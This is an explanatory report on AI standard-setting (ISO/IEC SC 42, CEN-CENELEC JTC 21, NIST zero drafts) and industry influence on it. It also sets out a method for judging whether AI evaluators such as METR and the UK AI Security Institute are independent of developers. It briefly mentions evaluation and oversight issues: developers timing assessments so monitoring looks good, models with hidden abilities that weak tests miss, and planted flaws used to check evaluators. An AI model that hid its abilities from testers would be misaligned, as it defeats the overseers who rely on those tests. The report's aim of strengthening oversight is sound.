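The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to involve more people at the start of standards development. In its "zero drafts" project, NIST accepts comments from anyone by email, then writes a preliminary standard and gives it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. NIST's *Outline* (2025), for a draft on testing and evaluating AI, explains that after this handover NIST will have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor.

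| | SC 42 | JTC 21 | NIST zero drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Experts from national bodies | Experts from national bodies, and some European interest groups | Anyone |
| Who pays for their time | Mostly the experts or their employers | Mostly the experts or their employers, with EU grants for some groups | NIST pays its own staff; commenters pay for themselves |
| Who decides | National bodies, through consensus procedures | National bodies, by a vote | NIST, until it hands the draft over |

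### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, tried to compile one. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn for variations of the committee's name. It added people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and a few from conference profiles and similar pages.

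| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together supplied 78 people, or 55%. Most of the corporate members worked for European companies, which usually had one representative each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

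The count may not represent the whole committee, which has more than 300 experts according to the ITU report. If it had exactly 300, the 78 members counted as industry would make up 26% of the committee if none of the uncounted members came from industry, and industry's share would be 78% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm everyone's membership, though several insiders told it that the list seemed accurate. It saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online, but a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise their membership than a civil servant does.

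The Commission replied that the work needs highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But two months before that questionnaire, the Commission had acknowledged in writing to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The membership may have changed, or the two statements may use different categories, since an "independent" could be a consultant to AI companies. Outsiders cannot check, because the questionnaire's results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform.

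Engineers from AI companies are worth including because they know which measurements are feasible and what a requirement would cost. But their expertise is less relevant to some of the questions JTC 21 has to answer. For example, the AI Act requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without giving a figure, and engineers have no special authority on how much discrimination a job applicant should accept.

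### How companies shape the text

Who does the work matters more than the number of seats. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that in practice about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Working groups often start with no draft and call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and everyone else then argues about changes to that company's text.

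Under the same rules, a multinational can join more national committees than a trade union, because it can pay the membership fee in every country where it has an office and put an employee on each committee. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points in a meeting, and later realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. This gave the company's staff more chances to influence what each country agreed and how firmly its delegation argued for it. It did not give Microsoft three votes, because a delegation leader must present the position that the national committee agreed.

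EU law guarantees small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups a place in standard-setting through four organisations, none of which can vote. According to the Commission, EU grants to the four total about €4.2 million a year on average, which covers their work on all standards, from toys to AI. They still have some influence, because the small-business organisation chairs the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness.

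Much of the text in European standards also starts in SC 42, where these organisations have no automatic right to take part. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that most of the 11 AI documents CEN and CENELEC had published by then came from ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory looked at seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was drawing on and that had a named editor, and found that company representatives had edited six of them.

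An international standard can define terms differently from the law it is adopted to support. American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, as the quality management standard under the AI Act. But ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert on both committees said that the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. Nobody had challenged that definition in SC 42, where the standard was not meant to show compliance with a law.

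The companies did not get what they wanted. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, and the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose. In October 2026 the Commission instead published the reference to a separate European standard, EN 18286:2026, which Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. This is evidence that a public authority can limit the industry's influence if it has the power to reject a standard. That influence was not necessarily small, though, since a Microsoft employee had edited the ISO text and was also JTC 21's editor for the European work.

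The argument also delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies were stalling on purpose, though they offered no proof. A committee's failure to agree can help companies by weakening a law for a while. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, partly so that the standards could be ready, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

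Industry text can also enter NIST's process, though more openly, because comments become part of the public record. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, asked NIST to add separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI and to draw on the Forum's own technical reports. One of these, the report on third-party assessments, lets developers decide when to involve outsiders. If NIST used it and SC 42 accepted the result, the developers' view of how outsiders should examine them could become part of an international standard.

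The Forum also wanted the draft to explain "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The idea is reasonable, since a model that only repeats information from a library book doesn't make an attack easier. But if a rival's model already gives an attacker the same help, a new model's marginal risk is close to zero, however dangerous both models are. Several developers could each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and each release would seem to add little risk.

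### Balance and disclosure

Some standards organisations, including the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), limit the share of a committee that any one interest may hold. Whether a committee meets such a limit depends on how it classifies its members. Of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, industry accounts for 38% if consultants are a separate interest and 55% if they count as industry. The group would meet a limit of half the seats under the first classification but exceed it under the second.

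Whether a consultant is independent of AI developers depends on the consultant's clients. One who advises hospitals on buying AI has different interests from one whom Amazon pays to attend. JTC 21 does not require consultants to declare publicly whom they represent, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Similarly, a headcount would record a professor as an academic even if her laboratory depends on a developer's grant.

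JTC 21 has no balance rule and could not apply one at present, because the only affiliation its platform shows for each expert is the national body that appointed them. When participants use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct also forbids them to reveal without consent who else attended or whom those people work for.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's relevant clients would exclude nobody. The Commission also argues that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with commercial interests in their documents,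 and that drafts have no legal effect. But finished standards do have legal effect, and their readers would still want to know who wrote them.

The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the complaint. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve the transparency of the bodies developing the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had already proposed a new standardisation law in October. The law would speed up the work and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). That could make large companies less dominant without reducing the industry's overall influence.

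### Standards for examiners

ISO and IEC also write standards for the organisations that do the examining. ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into types by their independence, so an evaluator that claims to follow it should say which type it is. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets impartiality requirements for firms that certify how organisations manage AI. An evaluator's claim to meet either standard is more convincing if an accreditation body has checked it.

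Even an impartial certificate of this kind is limited in scope. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act covers products. A developer could have well-run, certified risk management procedures and still release a dangerous model.

Some firms that sell assessments also help write the standards for them. JTC 21 is responsible for a standard on conformity assessment, and its members include people from DEKRA, a testing and certification company, and from the consultancies Deloitte and Ernst & Young. These firms know the work well, but they would gain from rules that require more of it. The Commission has previously hired Ernst & Young to assess draft standards. It is using its own staff for the AI standards, which avoids asking a firm to judge a text that its employees helped write.

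### Writing a test and judging a developer

For most high-risk systems, the AI Act lets the company assess its own product. The company can apply JTC 21's standard and claim the presumption of conformity without an outside examiner. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a first-party check, and it would remain one even if companies had no influence over the standard.

A precise standard gives a company less room to skew such a check in its favour. Under the Commission's criteria, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. NIST's draft is deliberately less specific because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast to prescribe methods. It plans a general framework to help people choose suitable tests. This is probably right for now, but a developer could follow the framework and still choose tests that it expects to pass.

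Standards for frontier models are further from being settled than those for recruitment software. In the EU, frontier model developers can follow the Code of Practice instead of a standard. Independent academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the groups that drafted the code, but Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the developers had workshops with the chairs that others could not attend.

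Unlike writing the test, judging a developer requires evidence about a particular model, and a standards committee has no right to inspect anything. If SC 42 had to rule on a Google model, the judges would include employees of Google's competitors and possibly Google's own staff.

Having rival developers on the committee is less of a problem when it writes definitions and methods of measurement, because members have the expertise to notice a rule that favours a competitor. A standards body can therefore do this work with reasonable independence from any single developer. It is less independent when it sets a pass mark, because developers share an interest in a lenient one, as they do in their own association. Suppose the leading models all score between 25 and 35 on a test of how much they would help an attacker, where a higher score is worse. Every developer would prefer a limit of 40 to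 a limit of 20. The committee could specify how to run and score the test, and leave a legislature or public regulator to set the limit.

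## How to test whether a body is independent

A claim that a body is independent is too vague to check unless it says who the body is independent of and for what task, as in "This body is independent of ___ when it ___." For example, METR might be independent of OpenAI when it investigates an incident there. The task matters because a standards committee may be independent enough to write a test but not to set its pass mark.

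Failing to specify whom a body should be independent from can even reverse the result of a test. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes an index that measures how well the law protects a regulator from politicians. A regulator scores higher on this index if it is funded by fees from the companies it regulates rather than by government grants. This makes sense if the concern is that a minister might cut the grant, but someone concerned about the companies' influence would score fee funding lower.

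### The eight questions

| Question | Where to look | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and can they stop? | Accounts, tax returns, lists of funders, the law that sets a levy | The developer supplies a large share and can stop at will |
| Who appoints and removes its leaders? | Bylaws, charter, trust deed or statute | The developer can dismiss the head or choose most of the board |
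| Who sets the agenda? | Mandate, work plan, the scope section of a report | The developer picks the models, risks and dates, and can rule out others |
| Who grants access? | Access agreement, or the limitations section of a report | The developer can end access without giving a reason |
| Who controls publication? | Publication clause, statements about redactions | The developer can block or reword findings, or hide its redactions |
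| What stakes and job prospects do staff have? | Conflict-of-interest policy, declarations, biographies | The person in charge owns shares in the developer or is discussing a job there |
| What happens after an adverse finding? | Past reports, then later contracts and lists of funders | Money, access or staff disappeared after criticism, with no other good explanation |
| What does the body disclose? | Its website, compared with the documents above | It calls itself independent but publishes neither its funders nor its terms |

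American nonprofits file a tax return, Form 990, that anyone can read. It gives the organisation's income, lists its directors and best-paid staff, and shows whether members or other outsiders can elect the board. The public copy usually omits donors' names, but private foundations have to list their grants in their own returns, so a reader can sometimes find a gift by searching those. This doesn't work for pooled funds, which mix many donors' money. Some annual reports also cover finances, such as the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

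Documents about access are the hardest to find. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The best substitute for these contracts is the limitations section of the evaluator's report, which should state which version of the model was tested, how long the test lasted and anything the developer refused to provide.

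Control over the agenda includes control over timing. Charnock and colleagues distinguish assessments that the developer schedules from unannounced ones that the evaluator schedules. A developer that picks the week can make sure its monitoring system works well that week.

Staff biographies show where people used to work but not where they hope to work next, so a reader can check whether the body makes its staff wait before joining a developer they have examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for people who join an auditor and for people who leave one.

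Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of Meta's Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that a body overseeing an AI company needs, at minimum, irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. They apply these standards to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and object that its governing agreement is not public and that its trustees serve terms of only one year. They are recommending their own board's model, and their list leaves out access to evidence. An AI evaluator cannot do without that access, though the Oversight Board can manage with little because it usually has the disputed post in front of it.

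### Which failures are decisive

The questions are not equally important, so a body should not be judged by the number it passes. A failure is decisive if it lets the developer stop or soften a damaging finding without readers noticing.

By this standard, a body is not independent if a developer has a secret veto over what it publishes. Nor is it independent if the developer can dismiss the people who write its findings, because they may soften a report to protect their jobs before anyone threatens them. Taking the developer's money rules out independence if the body would have to close without it.

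A body can offset most other failures. If the developer withholds a log, the evaluator can report that and draw a narrower conclusion. If the developer limits the agenda, the evaluator can state the limits, and someone else may be able to examine the rest. An expert who owns shares in the developer can explain a system to colleagues, as long as only colleagues who own none decide whether it is safe. A new body has no record of adverse findings, but it can protect itself with reserves and a good contract until it has one.

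Some failures are much worse in combination. Restricted access is tolerable when the evaluator can tell readers what it did not see. If the developer can also delete that disclosure, readers will mistake a partial examination for a full one.

If the funders or terms are secret, outsiders cannot answer the other questions. A missing answer about publication, dismissal or essential funding is a good enough reason not to call the body independent for that job until someone produces the relevant document, although it does not show that a developer controls the body.

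### The adverse-finding test

One way to test several of the eight at once is to ask whether the body could publish a finding that badly hurts its largest funder and still exist the next year.

The first half depends on the publication clause and on who can dismiss the authors. The second half is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year, gets $4 million of it from one developer and has $5 million in reserve. If the developer leaves, the reserve covers the gap for 15 months, which is probably long enough to find another funder or cut costs. If the evaluator got $8 million from the developer and had $2 million in reserve, the reserve would cover the gap for three months. The 15% threshold that accountants use is a sensible warning level, but a funder's share of income is of little use unless you also know the size of the reserve and how much notice the funder must give.

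The largest funder may not be the party with the most power, since developers can refuse a nonprofit access to their models even if it takes none of their money. The test should therefore also be applied to the body's most important supplier of access. In both cases, "exist" should mean doing the same work, so an evaluator that keeps its office but can no longer test frontier models would not count as existing.

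A government institute's largest funder is the government, so the test is whether it would publish a finding that embarrasses ministers. An institute that readily publishes bad news about a developer might still withhold a finding that the government's own favourite AI project is unsafe.

### Formal and actual independence

A body's formal independence is the protection written into its statutes, bylaws and contracts. Its actual independence is how freely it behaves. Political scientists have compared the two for regulators and found that they match poorly.

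In *Shall the law set them free?* (2012), Hanretty and Koop studied 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They scored each regulator's formal independence from politicians using its legal rules, such as the length of the head's term. They measured actual independence by how long 321 chief executives stayed in office and how often a new government was followed by a new head within six months.

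Scores for formal and actual independence had almost no simple correlation (0.03, where 1 is a perfect match). A relationship appeared only when Hanretty and Koop allowed for other differences between countries, including the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a decision. Even then, they call the effect "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence went with about a quarter of a standard deviation more actual independence. A similar increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect.

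A plausible explanation is that legal protection works only where people expect someone to enforce it. If so, a clause in an evaluator's contract that guarantees publication would be worth more if the evaluator could afford to take the developer to court.

Gilardi and Maggetti also report a weak link between formal and actual independence, in a smaller sample of 16 European regulators. Formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

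Strong formal protection may even encourage political appointments, because a government that cannot give a regulator orders has more reason to put an ally in charge. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 Western European regulators between 1996 and 2013. The share of appointees with ties to a governing party was 14% at the fifth of regulators with the least formal independence and 35% at the fifth with the most. The pattern remained after he allowed for differences between countries and for each regulator's size and age. Party ties do not prove that these appointees did what the party wanted.

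This result is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's. A friendly head who serves a full term would look independent in a count of early departures. Hanretty and Koop found no sign of subservience among heads who had served at least 12 years, but that group would not have included a friendly head who served one ordinary term. A reader should therefore check who got the job as well as how secure it is. Frequent changes of head are still a bad sign, and the US centre that tests frontier models lost two heads within months in 2026.

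These studies mostly measured independence from politicians, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a contract protects an evaluator from a developer. For independence from industry, Gilardi and Maggetti suggest looking at how often people move between the regulator and the companies, how often the two sides meet, whether the budget is adequate, and how much the companies influence the rules. Outsiders can check job moves and the budget but can rarely count meetings.

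### Reading a record of adverse findings

Formal rules predict conduct poorly, so a body's past conduct should carry a lot of weight. If a body has published a damaging finding about a company it relies on, that is evidence of independence, because a body under the company's influence would avoid doing so.

A longer publication record is better evidence of whether an evaluator is independent. Suppose an independent evaluator would publish something damaging in 30% of its reports, and a dependent one in 5%. The chance of finding nothing damaging in three reports would be 34% for the independent evaluator and 86% for the dependent one, so an evaluator with that record could easily be either. For ten reports, the chances would be about 3% and 60%, so ten reports with nothing damaging would be strong evidence of dependence. Most evaluators of frontier AI have published only a few reports on any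 one developer, so their records are still weak evidence either way.

The calculation assumes that the models had flaws to find. A developer with an unusually safe model would get clean reports from every evaluator. Outsiders also see only the findings a body published, so an evaluator could build a reputation for toughness by publishing minor criticisms and leaving out the serious one.

Whom the body criticizes also matters, because an evaluator risks little by criticizing a funder's rival. The most convincing evidence of independence is a finding that hurt a company the body depended on and that the company disputed.

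An oversight body can influence a company without being independent of it. Yoshino and Lemos write that, by the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the Board's 300 or more recommendations in whole or in part. The Board may be persuasive, or it may tend to recommend things Meta is willing to do. The only way to tell is to examine what the Board recommended, especially the recommendations Meta rejected.

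### Five bodies compared

The last column of the table describes a hypothetical university laboratory that tests chatbots. The university pays a tenured professor to run it, and she chooses the topics and publishes without anyone's approval. One developer gives the laboratory $300,000 a year in credits for its models and can cancel them with 30 days' notice. The laboratory's papers mention the credits but not the notice period. Several of its doctoral students hope to work for the developer, and the laboratory has not yet published anything that would hurt the company.

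Each column concerns independence from developers. The body modelled on FINRA is hypothetical, so its answers assume that a law makes membership compulsory and that a public regulator supervises the body.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | METR | UK AI Security Institute | Body modelled on FINRA | Invented laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Fail: members, who can leave after an initial period | Mostly pass: donors, but free model use from developers; largest donor's share unknown | Pass: taxpayers | Pass: compulsory fees | Fail: developer can cancel the credits |
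| Who appoints? | Fail: members' representatives oversee the director | Unknown how it chooses its board | Pass: the government | Pass if public members have no ties to developers | Pass: the university |
| Who sets the agenda? | Fail: members oversee the work | Mixed: its own research is free, but developers limit work inside them | Pass: the institute and ministers | Pass, with the regulator's approval of rules | Pass: the professor |
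| Who grants access? | Fail: members choose what to share | Fail: developers | Fail: developers, voluntarily | Pass if the law compels access | Mixed: developer can end the credits, but the public product remains |
| Who controls publication? | Unknown whether members can veto a report | Varies by project | Terms with developers unknown | Depends on the law | Pass: the professor |
| Staff stakes and jobs? | Unknown | Mixed: policy and disclosures, but staff have worked for developers | Staff holdings unknown | Unknown | Mixed: students want jobs there |
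| After an adverse finding? | No published assessments of members | Pass so far: OpenAI signed another agreement | Unclear: access was in doubt, then testing continued | Pass by design: payers cannot withdraw | Unknown: no such finding yet |
| What does it disclose? | Mixed: source of funds and type of board | Mixed: names many supporters, but not amounts | Mixed: budget, but access terms unknown | Depends on the law | Mixed: credits, but not the notice period |

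An answer marked unknown may exist in a contract or filing somewhere, but a reader should not count it as a pass.

The Forum's column shows how it would fare as an independent judge of its members, a role it does not claim. It would fail because its members both pay for it and control it. That matters much less for its actual work, such as sharing information about threats, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes.

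No known failure disqualifies all of METR's work, so it makes sense to judge each project separately. Its August investigation of the Hugging Face attack does well because METR published a detailed account that damaged OpenAI. The monitoring pilot that OpenAI hosted the same summer fails on publication because OpenAI could keep its redactions hidden. METR has raised enough that it could probably survive losing any one donor, but nobody can confirm this without knowing the size of its largest gift. Losing access to both OpenAI and Anthropic would do more damage.

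The UK institute passes on money, appointments and the agenda when tested for independence from developers. It also has the skills and equipment to run its own tests, as it showed in 2025 when it led a joint exercise with Singapore that Adan and colleagues studied. When tested for independence from British ministers, it fails on money and appointments, and its independence on the agenda is doubtful. Gilardi and Maggetti propose that a regulator "cannot be a servant of two masters", which implies that dependence on politicians goes with independence from industry. The institute does not fit this neatly, since it depends on ministers for its budget and on developers for the models it tests.

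A body modelled on FINRA has the best answers, partly because it is hypothetical. Its advantage over the others would come from a law compelling developers to fund it and open their files to it. Without that law, most of its answers would resemble the Forum's. Even with the law, it would be less independent of developers as a group than of any single developer.

The laboratory would survive publishing a damaging report, because the university pays the professor, but it might be unable to test the next model if the developer cancelled its credits. The university could cheaply remove most of that risk by setting aside $300,000 to buy a year's use of the developer's models at the normal price.

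### Wrong results

A body can pass all eight questions and still do poor work. Gilardi and Maggetti cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had more than 2,500 staff, important powers, and independence both on paper and in practice. Critics still blamed it for supervising banks too lightly before the 2008 financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

An AI oversight body could pass every test of independence and still be wrong about whether a model is safe. For example, a public institute might have guaranteed funding, legal access to every model and full freedom to publish, but its staff might not know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities. If they tested a dangerous model with clumsy prompts, they could see nothing alarming and honestly report that it is safe.

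Competence therefore needs a separate check. One method is to give the body a model in which someone else has planted a flaw and see whether the body finds it. Another is to have a second evaluator repeat some of the body's tests. Independence and competence may also support each other. *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Hanretty and Koop, 2017) compared competition authorities in 30 mostly rich countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work. This average result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any particular institute is competent.

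A body can also pass the test because the influence on it is undocumented. A director may owe her job to a friendship, or all the staff may share the developer's assumptions about which risks matter. The questions about appointments and staff reveal some of this influence, but only if whoever asks them looks beyond the formal rules.

A body can also fail these questions and still act independently. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, would fail on money and appointments, yet its inspections are strict because its members fear one another's accidents. The Health Effects Institute takes voluntary funding from carmakers, yet it has confirmed findings they had reason to dislike. In both cases, something other than the usual safeguards protected the body's independence. A reader who suspects that a body has wrongly failed can look for similar protection, such as a second sponsor with opposing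 interests or a regulator that can shut down the companies involved.

A test can wrongly pass a body that isn't independent or wrongly fail one that is, and which mistake matters more depends on what the reader plans to do with the result. A legislator deciding whether an evaluator's clean report can replace a government inspection should worry most about a wrong pass, because the evaluator may be the only one to examine the model. A journalist who has received a warning from an evaluator with poor answers should worry more about a wrong failure, because poor answers give much more reason to doubt an evaluator's praise of the company that pays it than to ignore its criticism.
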